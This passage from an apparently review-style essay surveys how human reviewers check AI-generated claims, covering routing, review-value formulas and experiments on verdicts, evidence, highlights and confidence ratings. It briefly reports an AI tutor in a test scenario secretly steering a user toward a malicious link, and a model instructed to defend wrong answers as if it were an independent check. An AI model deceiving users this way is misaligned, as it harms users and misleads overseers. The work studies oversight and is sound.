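### Errors among accepted claims

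Masimov and colleagues also had the physician review 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without showing the physician the models' verdicts. Five were wrong. The sample deliberately included every claim that a second model, GPT-5.4, had disputed in a larger set of 300. After adjustment for this, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

Of the 11 disputed claims, 3 were wrong (27.3%), compared with 2 of the 89 others (2.2%). GPT-5.4 disputed fewer than 4% of the accepted claims, so a reviewer who checked only the disputed ones would find nearly a third of the errors the first checker had missed. That share is very uncertain because the sample contained so few errors, but the second opinion takes little human time.

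GPT-5.4 was much less useful for weeding out false alarms, because it too rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the first checker had flagged by mistake. The two models come from the same company and read the same passages, so agreement between them was weak evidence that a flag was right.

Some systems go further and release whatever the check accepts. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested such a system on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system predicted whether the court had found a violation, accepted some predictions automatically and sent the others to a person. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company. Only 200 of the cases had scores from a language model, so the result for all 1,000 comes from a simpler classifier based on word frequencies.

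Tuning raised the share of would-be errors that the system sent to a person from 72.1% to 96.3%, and cut the share of all cases that ended with an unreviewed wrong prediction from 3.8% to 0.5%. The systems in the study ranked cases about equally well, with AUROCs around 0.83, so Saka credits the improvement to better decisions about when to send a case to a person.

Tuning made the selection better than chance, but reviewers still had to check most of the cases. The accepted predictions were 96.8% accurate, which implies that the tuned system accepted only about 16% of the cases and sent reviewers the other 84%. The untuned system sent them about 73% of the cases and caught 72.1% of the errors, no better than choosing cases at random.

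### Ranking by consequence as well as risk

How much a claim is worth checking depends on the harm an error would cause as well as how likely the error is. A military summary may be more likely to misspell a village's name than to report an unconfirmed unit as friendly, but the second error could get people killed.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking each output by

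review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost of review.

Risk is the estimated chance that the output is wrong. Repairability, from 0 to 1, reflects how easily the error can be corrected from the available evidence. Suppose the spelling has a 40% chance of being wrong, an impact of 1 and a review time of one minute. The unit's allegiance has a 10% chance of being wrong, an impact of 20 and a review time of two minutes. If both are fully repairable, their values are 0.4 and 1.0, so the officer should check the unit first.

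To weigh a claim's risk of error against its impact, reviewers need scores that can be read as probabilities, so that about a tenth of the claims with a score of 10% are wrong. Sorting claims by risk alone only requires scores that put them in the right order, which is all that AUROC measures.

Park and colleagues tested the formula on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them wrong because the researchers had altered them. With a budget to review 20% of the answers, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the errors unreviewed and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest share possible at that budget. But the two rankings selected different errors. If an error counted as removed only when the reviewed answer had a definite correction in the data, 88.1% of errors remained after ranking by risk and 71.6% after ranking by review value.

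The improvement came from choosing errors that were easy to repair, such as altered numbers. The formula left every answer that overstated the scope of a finding below the cutoff. When Park and colleagues weighted the errors by impact, ranking by review value left 66.8% of the harm unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for ranking by risk. The researchers had set the repairability and impact weights by hand, and raising all the repairability weights by 0.2 erased the improvement.

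Repairability may matter less to the staff officer than this formula suggests. An officer who cannot correct a doubtful claim can delete it or mark it as unconfirmed, and either protects the commander. Impact and checking time seem more useful to add to risk. No human reviewer took part in the test, so it does not show how well people would set such weights under pressure.

### Time saved and errors let through

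Flags can also reduce the time each check takes by showing the reviewer where to look. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three review strategies for the main US food assistance program. In the first, staff used a risk score to choose cases, then searched parts of each case for errors. In the second, they used AI flags that pointed to specific discrepancies in the file. In the third, they checked flags in order of risk, then searched the cases without flags.

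The simulation assumed that staff needed 5 minutes to review a flag and corrected 80% of the real errors they looked at. It also assumed that searching one part of a case took 10 minutes and had a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. Of the 27 states and districts with error rates above a federal threshold, flags alone brought 19 below it, risk scores alone 25, and the combination 26. Where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time as the combination.

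Chohlas-Wood also assumed that 80% of flags were right, about twice the precision in the medical audit and in the test on 6,921 claims. At 80% precision, each corrected error takes 5 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 8 minutes of review. At 40% it takes about 16 minutes, which is still far less than an unguided search would need. If one in ten of the parts it covered contained an error, an unguided search would take 10 / (0.1 × 0.5), or 200 minutes, per corrected error.

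The larger weakness is that AI cannot flag errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumption about which errors AI could detect, the number of places where flags alone succeeded ranged from 14 to all 27. The combined strategy also missed unflagged errors in any case that had a flag, because staff checked only what was flagged. No AI system read any case files in this study, so AI's real detection rate is unknown.

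Time saved is a poor measure of a check if more errors get through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, puts the two on one scale by calculating the cost of an error at which a tool stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra errors let through per task.

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if correcting each extra error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, on average. The false cargo report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship could have done far more harm than the loss of ten hours' work.

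#### How long to check

The earlier arithmetic treated a check as complete or absent, but a reviewer can also look for a short time and move on. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A reviewer who weighs time against harm should check for

*V* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes, with *q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*),

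where *q* is the chance of an error, *c* the cost in minutes of one that gets through and *R* the time needed to fix one. Below the threshold *q*†, checking is not worth the time. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10 and missing it costs 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of error then deserves about 12 minutes and one with a 2% chance about 4.

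In the example of 200 claims, about 20% of the flagged claims and 1.8% of the others are wrong, a ratio of 10.8. If all errors do equal harm and take a minute on average to find, the rule gives each flagged claim ln 10.8, or about 2.4 minutes, before the reviewer turns to the rest. That adds up to about 85 minutes, so an officer with only twenty would spend all of them on flagged claims. A reviewer with more than 85 minutes should divide the extra time equally among all claims, flagged or not.

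The model also predicts that a reviewer who underestimates the error rate will finish sooner and let more errors through. Lijo tested this with a Claude model as the reviewer, giving it the ability to look up figures from companies' financial filings. It checked 40 drafts of nine figures each, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts.

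Also telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference, and most of those reviews still checked nothing. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up the relevant figure, so errors got through only when it did not look. An absence of flags might affect a person the way the false 3% affected this model, but people do not follow written cost estimates as closely as an AI reviewer does, so the experiment cannot give a value for *d*_U.

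## Experiments that show reviewers a machine's verdict or its evidence

Five experiments measured how people respond to an automated checker's output. In some, a program decided the claims it was confident about and people judged the rest. In others, researchers varied what people saw beside each claim, such as a verdict, an explanation or the evidence alone. Evidence alone misled people less than a verdict with reasons did. Such a verdict made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

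### Giving people the uncertain claims

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) report the fullest test in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

The automated checker was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model with extra training. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and kept the runs with valid formatting, an average of about 33 per sentence. They took the most common verdict as the final one and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. This was a self-consistency check on the checker's verdicts, not on Gemini's original answers.

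The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people, recruited through the paid research site Prolific and allowed to search online, were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of about five people was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7%.

But people did better than the checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. Their majority vote scored 71.3% on these sentences, while the checker scored 60.5%. Letting people decide these sentences and keeping the checker's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

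That gain amounts to about 30 sentences. The checker made roughly 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences sent to people. Reviewing 15% of the sentences therefore gave people a chance to correct 47% of the errors. Nobody reviewed the other 125 or so errors, where more than 62% of the runs had agreed on the wrong verdict. Even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

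The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 89.3% may be slightly too high. But a range of other thresholds also beat the checker alone.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar gain with statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted the estimates to match how often such statements were true. They first measured how well 1,501 people judged statements when shown these probabilities. They then used the results to design several ways of combining people with the model, and tested these on about 2,000 other people.

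GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for people without AI. Accuracy reached 74.7% when people judged only the statements with probabilities between about 40% and 67% and the program decided the rest.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found almost no benefit. Their questions ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive behavior by an AI assistant. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone. Because it was the best of several rules, even that small gain may be due to chance.

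There was little to gain, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The confidence scores were also poor at identifying those questions. On the deception tasks, every confidence measure had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing.

Better models may leave even less for people to correct. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, replaced GPT-4o. The best rule would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but accuracy would be only 0.4 percentage points higher than the 86.4% the model would achieve alone. This estimate assumes people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels, so its true accuracy was probably above 86.4%.

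These results do not rule out a larger role for the staff officer, who may have information that the model lacks, such as which patrols tend to miscount vehicles. The participants in these experiments had no such extra information.

### Evidence or a verdict

When a claim reaches a human reviewer, the checker can also show some of its output. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different part or arrangement of the checker's output.

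On the 280 uncertain sentences, people without help scored 67.3%. (One figure caption gives 69.3%, but the paper's separate results for right and wrong verdicts average to 67.3%.) People who saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the checker's reasoning or verdict, scored 73.3%. No other display produced a statistically significant improvement.

The checker's verdicts raised people's scores when they were right and lowered them when they were wrong. When the checker was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict scored 86%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. Their overall score of 69.8% implies that they scored about 45% when the checker was wrong, compared with 61.5% without help. Adding the confidence score did not prevent this drop.

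A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also lowered accuracy when the checker was wrong. The drop with a verdict alone was not quite statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that a bare verdict is safe. Neither search results without selected quotations nor a display with two opposing arguments helped or harmed reviewers. However, the display with opposing arguments contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

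The quotations may have helped because a checker can draw the wrong conclusion from sound evidence. For example, it might find the report of fourteen trucks at the bridge but conclude that the report supports "forty". An officer who sees the report without the checker's conclusion can still notice the mismatch.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern earlier, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They gave 80 Prolific workers claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, half of them false. Workers judged 59% of the claims correctly with only the claim, 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia and 74% with an explanation by GPT-3.5. When the explanation reached the wrong conclusion, accuracy fell to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

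Xu and colleagues tested another display, which showed GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They used 122 questions for which the model had low confidence. The table compares the three experiments by whether the machine's answer or verdict was right.

| Study and display | Accuracy when machine was right | Accuracy when machine was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Si and colleagues, claim only | 61% | 49% |
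| Si and colleagues, passages | 79% | 54% |
| Si and colleagues, explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Jain and colleagues, no help | 71% | 62% |
| Jain and colleagues, evidence | 79% | 64% |
| Jain and colleagues, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |
| Xu and colleagues, no help | 44% | 19% |
| Xu and colleagues, two likely answers | 61% | 25% |

In Xu's experiment, the gain of 17.4 percentage points when the model was right was statistically significant. The gain of 5.3 points when it was wrong was not, so the display did not clearly help people catch the model's errors. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, noting that people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time even when the model was wrong. But people did no worse on these questions than those without help, so many who adopted a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong without it.

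The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only the ones the model was unsure about. This avoided the uneven effect, but the combined answers were no more accurate overall than those of people working without help. The method also failed on every deception question. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The program split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the tutor's behavior was suspicious.

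#### When a verdict does better than evidence

The figures from Si and Jain give a rough idea of how reliable a verdict must be before it is worth showing. Let *G* be the accuracy gained by showing a verdict with reasons instead of evidence alone when the verdict is right, and *L* the accuracy lost when it is wrong. The verdict gives higher accuracy overall if the share of verdicts that are right is above

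*L* / (*G* + *L*).

In Si's experiment, *G* was 87 − 79 = 8 points and *L* was 54 − 35 = 19, so the break-even accuracy was 19/27, or 70%. The explanations were right 78% of the time, which is only slightly higher, so the two displays had similar overall accuracy. In Jain's experiment, the break-even accuracy was about 74%, but the checker was right on only 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, so routing had selected the sentences on which a verdict was least useful.

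These thresholds are approximate, because people might respond differently to a more reliable checker. Still, they are a reason not to present a flag as a verdict when errors are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, only 30% of the flags were right, far below either threshold. A tool could instead use the flags to decide which source passages to show the officer first, without stating that the claims are wrong.

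Si and colleagues also showed people either arguments for both sides or an explanation together with the passages. Both formats reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but neither led to significantly higher accuracy than the passages alone.

### Fast explanations and missed errors

Explanations can save a lot of time. Si's workers took about one minute per claim when given an explanation and two and a half minutes when given passages. A study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, shows the drawbacks this speed can have when people check AI output against a document, a task close to the staff officer's.

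Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 Prolific participants in the United States each judge 15 answers about three articles on endangered animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of them were wrong, with plausible errors that a model wrote at the researchers' request. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a model's explanation.

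| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught, implied | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected, implied | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, then

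share accepted − share of judgments right = 0.6*w* − 0.3.

For the explanation group, this is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *w* is about 0.595. People therefore accepted about 60% of the wrong answers. This is an estimate because 30% was only the average share of wrong answers, but the direct comparison also found the explanation group significantly worse at catching errors.

Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The differences between 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% were not statistically significant, so the explanation might seem to save time with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy would be even more misleading at the lower error rates of many real tasks. Suppose people behaved the same way with the 1,000 claims in the earlier example, 50 of them wrong. The explanation group would miss about 30 errors and reject 18 correct claims, making 48 mistakes. The full-article group would miss 13 errors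 and reject 87 correct claims, making 100 mistakes. The explanation group would be more accurate overall but let through more than twice as many errors.

However, the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, even when it was wrong, so the explanations were not a fair test of an honest checker. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes pointed out an error despite its instructions, but participants generally saw one-sided arguments presented as independent checks. The result is a reason not to ask a model to defend its own summary, but a model told to look for errors might do much better.

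The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had written the answers. On a seven-point scale, the explanation group rated their trust in it at 5.4, compared with 4.1 for the full-article group and 4.3 for the group that saw paragraphs. The three groups trusted their supporting material about equally, so an explanation can make the original output seem more reliable even if people do not consider the explanation especially trustworthy.

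The group with three paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected the most correct answers. The paragraphs may have left out information that people needed to confirm an answer, just as checking the quarry claim requires both reports. What people were shown made little difference to their accuracy on short factual answers. On answers that listed or summarized several points, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. A tool that shows the officer a passage should therefore make it easy to open the whole report.

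Showing people evidence does not always save them time. In Jain's experiment, people spent longer on each sentence with every display than without help, and longest with search results alone. People without help could choose how much to search, so reading the supplied results may have added work.

### Confident predictions and effort

A prediction may also make people check a claim less carefully. In the first stage of Agarwal's experiment, people spent about 40% less time on statements GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. This resembles a reviewer hurrying past unflagged claims, although statements that are easy for the model may also be quicker for people to judge.

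The second stage gives a better estimate of the effect of the display itself, because people judged some statements with GPT-4o's probability and others without it. Showing the probability reduced the average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and the share of statements for which people reported using outside sources from 69.4% to 63.0%. People saved about seven seconds per statement when the probability was above 75%, but about one second when it was between 25% and 75%.

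Despite this loss of effort, showing the probabilities raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. The researchers estimated that people's own judgments, apart from what they learned from GPT-4o, became only slightly less accurate. The largest loss was 2.7 percentage points, on statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false.

People still gave confident predictions too little weight. When GPT-4o's probability was above 69% or below 33%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. They note that an earlier study found the opposite pattern in radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but showed no sign of overconfidence.

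This seems to conflict with Jain's finding that people followed the checker too readily. But Jain's main display comparison covered only sentences on which the checker had low confidence, while Agarwal's covered the full range. The two results are consistent if people adjust too little for how reliable a prediction is, and so follow weak predictions too often and strong ones too rarely.

Probabilities also help reviewers little with uncertain claims. Once Agarwal's program had decided the clear cases, showing people the probabilities for the remaining ones raised overall accuracy only from 74.7% to 74.9%, which was not significant. A probability near 50% mainly shows that the model is uncertain. A relevant quotation may still settle the question, as it sometimes did for Jain's participants.

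### Practice, pay and the people tested

Jain and colleagues reported their highest accuracy, 91.3%, when they combined routing with evidence and a majority vote. That was two percentage points higher than when they used routing to people without help. However, the people who saw the evidence in this test took part later, and many could have gained practice in the earlier experiments.

A later round compared people with and without evidence at the same time. The participants came from the same pool but now had more experience. Individuals without help scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing sentences to this round's participants gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. Much of the earlier two-point gain may therefore have come from practice, or from better participants returning more often.

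Practice did not protect people from misleading verdicts. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individuals in this later round scored 74.1% without help but 70.0% when they saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score together, a statistically significant difference. This fullest display had given no clear benefit in the earlier round but now lowered scores, probably because people's own judgments had become more accurate, so a misleading verdict was more likely to replace a correct one.

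When participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, verdicts with reasoning still misled them if the checker was wrong. The benefit of evidence was also smaller and no longer statistically significant, as participants scored 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without it.

Evidence has been shown most clearly to help people with little practice at the task. The verdict with reasoning in Jain's study and the explanation in Irons's study changed which answers people accepted but did not improve their overall accuracy. Agarwal's probabilities reduced errors when people had to judge every statement, but people who saw them were still slightly less accurate than GPT-4o alone.

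All five experiments recruited their participants through Prolific. Xu's participants were selected as fact-checkers but were not experts in the subjects they judged. None of the experiments tested people checking reports from their own profession with stakes as high as those of a military briefing.

The staff officer probably resembles Jain's practiced participants more than the beginners, at least in familiarity with the task. A direct link to the source report may save the officer from searching through forty reports, even if it does not improve the officer's judgment of the passage. Adding the checker's verdict is harder to justify, because the practiced participants did worse with the display that included it.

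## Experiments with highlighted text, confidence ratings and conflicting answers

A check can also mark the output itself, by coloring doubtful phrases, attaching a confidence rating or showing where repeated answers conflict. A reader can take in these marks faster than a source passage. But most studies of these marks measure how much people trust or believe a text, rather than how many errors they miss.

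### From doubt to a changed decision

Suppose the staff officer's summary gives forty trucks instead of fourteen, and a tool highlights the number. To correct it, the officer would normally have to doubt the number, open the patrol's report, notice that it gives fourteen, and change the summary. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to AI errors, calls these four steps skepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance. The officer can stop at any step, for example by doubting the number but having no time to look it up. The officer can also skip the middle two steps and delete the number without checking it.

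All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. If a display has no effect, researchers who measure only reliance cannot tell whether people ignored the display or looked for the error and failed to find it. A brighter highlight might help if people ignored the display, but not if they couldn't find the error.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) collected enough data to separate some of these steps. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from "Theta", an invented AI system that was wrong half the time. Some responses included links to generally accurate web pages.

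People received a wrong answer with links 616 times and opened a link in 154 of those cases. When they opened a link, they gave the right answer 37.0% of the time (about 57 cases), compared with 24.2% when they didn't. In the other 97 cases, they still agreed with Theta, either because they missed the relevant passage or because they read it and trusted Theta anyway. People chose whether to open the links, so the difference may partly reflect that more careful people were more likely to open them.

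### General warnings

The simplest mark is a notice that the output may contain errors. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people each rate the accuracy of 18 answers. Six answers were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer.

The warning lowered people's ratings of the fabricated answers without significantly changing their ratings of the genuine ones. This is better than general suspicion, which would have lowered both. But the effect was small, and GPT-3.5 had written the fabrications on request. In one obvious case, it changed a color from white to neon green. The warning also made people click "dislike" more often, but it barely changed how often they shared an answer.

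Blanchard and colleagues conclude that, of the measures they reviewed, general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial they cite, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another, discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of it in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

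A general warning also applies to all sixty claims in the officer's summary, so it cannot help the officer choose which to check. Telling people where a system tends to fail may work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which such descriptions helped people find errors in three kinds of task. The officer's summary could include a note that the model often attaches details from one report to events in another.

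### Highlighted text

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of marking doubtful text. In the experiment, 104 employees of a technology company saw an answer about Beyoncé's films next to a Wikipedia paragraph that they were to treat as correct. About half of the answer was wrong.

Participants first rated the plain answer and then the six marked versions, which used three styles, each applied once to whole phrases and once to smaller groups of words. The first style colored all the text on a scale from red for low factuality to green for high. The second highlighted only the low-scoring parts, and the third added numerical scores and colored underlines.

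On a seven-point scale, average trust in the system was 2.63 for the plain answer and 3.21 to 3.62 for the marked versions, although the wording was the same and half of it was wrong. Some of this increase may be reasonable, because a system is more useful if it marks its own errors. The 17 people who had first rated the answer as fairly accurate or better lowered their trust after seeing the marks, while the other 87 raised theirs, so people seem to have used the marks as information about the system.

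Higher trust does not mean people miss fewer errors, and nobody in this experiment had to find an error, correct the answer or decide whether to use it. Participants always saw the plain version first, so some of the increase in trust may also come from seeing the same answer repeatedly.

The scores were also unrealistically good, because the researchers wrote them by hand to match the errors. A real detector would give some errors a high score. Readers who had learned to trust the colors might accept those errors more readily than in plain text. This risk may be greatest with the style that participants liked best, which colored everything and so would show a missed error in green. In the earlier arithmetic for a skimming reviewer, flags helped or harmed depending on how many unflagged errors the reviewer still caught, and a trust rating does not measure that number.

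Do and colleagues also tested two designs that raised trust but made answers seem harder to check. Both showed which parts of the Wikipedia paragraph the answer came from. Trust rose to 3.40 with numbered references and to 3.23 with highlighted source text, but people rated ease of checking at 3.81 for both designs, compared with 4.29 for the plain version. Some commented that the markings were distracting.

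A more demanding experiment, by Bo and colleagues, measured whether people followed a language model's advice. As Blanchard and colleagues describe it, 400 people received advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. Highlighting the uncertain words reduced overreliance in at least some settings, as did the two other interventions tested. But the interventions generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, and in some conditions people became more confident after a poor decision.

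Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024) built HILL, a program that highlights suspected fabrications in ChatGPT's answers. They surveyed 17 people about its interface, tested its detector on 128 questions and interviewed five users about their reliance on the answers. They conclude that the tool makes people more cautious. Five interviews cannot show whether cautious users catch more errors, or whether they become less careful with unhighlighted text.

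The most direct test would be to give people a text with known errors, highlight parts of it with a real detector, and count the errors they miss in the unhighlighted parts. A second group would read the same text without highlights. Neither the evaluation of HILL nor the experiment on Beyoncé's films used this design. Bo and colleagues used problems that called for a single answer, which do not resemble a long summary where a reader might skip the unmarked claims.

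### Confidence ratings

A confidence rating grades a claim or a whole answer instead of marking suspicious words. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such ratings with 5,151 regular users of generative AI in the United States. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug.

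About 4,100 of the participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or cautious wording. The experimenters assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right.

On a five-point scale, people who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 on average, while those who saw low confidence rated it 3.62. The difference is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. The same participants also rated right answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62. The displayed confidence therefore changed people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, even though it carried no information.

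Warren and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the confidence rating depended on whether the answer was right. A high rating seems to have made a wrong answer more believable, much as it did a right one. With a real check, confidence ratings would help people only to the extent that the ratings tracked accuracy.

The small effect may not predict well how people behave at work. Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, but they did not have to check the answer or act on it. An officer who has to decide what to check might pay much more attention to a rating, or learn over many briefings to ignore it.

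After giving their ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right. Their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if they had seen a high confidence rating and 0.41 if they had seen a low one. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that tools should lean toward cautious ratings, since people seem to judge a confident error harshly. However, this would give the officer more false alarms, because more correct claims would get low ratings.

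#### What people think confidence means

The same researchers interviewed eight people about how they understood a chatbot's confidence. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another said a rating would help them decide how much research to do. Both would check highly rated answers less, and the first might not check them at all.

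Leiser and colleagues asked nine people who tried early mock-ups of HILL to name the three features they found most helpful. Six chose links to sources, and nobody chose a general disclaimer. Three chose a color-coded confidence rating, but others could not work out what went into it.

A self-consistency check measures only how often samples agree, not any of the things the interviewees described. If 17 of 20 samples agree on the number of trucks, a tool might display "85% confidence", but claims with that score could be right much more or much less than 85% of the time. A plainer label, such as "17 of 20 answers agree", would at least avoid suggesting that the program had checked the patrol's report.

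### Conflicting answers

A tool can show people the conflict itself instead of reducing disagreement to a rating. The experiment with Theta gives some evidence on this, because 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half.

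The table shows how people responded to Theta's answers in general. The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers, which were equally common.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | People's own accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
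| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

When an explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 69.7% of people still agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. With no explanation, 73.2% agreed, averaged over answers with and without sources. A visible contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but it lowered agreement only slightly below the level with no explanation.

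This comparison is weaker than the others because the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment also cannot show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

#### Showing repeated samples

Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) built *RELIC*, a tool that lets people explore the disagreement among samples from one model. Like Farquhar's method for single claims, it turns each claim in an answer into a question, but it looks for the replies in other samples of the whole text. Colored bars above key words show how many samples support or contradict them. Clicking a bar shows the alternatives and the sentences they came from.

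For the ten truck counts in the earlier example, the display would show that six samples support "fourteen", and a click would reveal "forty" three times and "twelve" once. Comparing samples without such a tool is hard. In a preliminary study, five people compared samples by hand, and none generated more than five per question. One said they would look at only three samples even if they had ten.

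Ten people then used RELIC to check a model's biography of Don Featherstone. On average, they rated it 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use, but rated their confidence while using it at only 4.6. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group and did not report how many errors people found or missed. The study shows that people are able and willing to use such a display, but not that it makes them more accurate.

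It also shows that people draw different conclusions from the same bars. One participant thought that any claim missing from most samples should be deleted. Another would keep a detail as long as nothing contradicted it. Some made claims vaguer, for example by changing "2007" to "2000s", which can remove either an error or a correct date.

One participant said, "I felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue." But an error that the model repeats consistently would have blue bars from the start, and editing a text until all its bars are blue could replace a correct but unusual claim with a common mistake. Three of the ten participants asked for evidence from outside the model.

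The think-aloud study that preceded the Theta experiment suggests that repetition reassures people. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and some said they had become more confident because it kept giving the same answer. Conflicting answers could have the opposite effect. After ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, one person asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Displaying several samples may therefore prompt useful checking when the answers conflict, but give false reassurance when they repeat an error.

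#### When the program and the reader disagree

The bars are useful only if the program and the reader agree on what counts as a conflict. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Three small open models wrote the answers, ten for each of 100 prompts. The researchers compared these ratings with several automatic measures of consistency, including semantic entropy.

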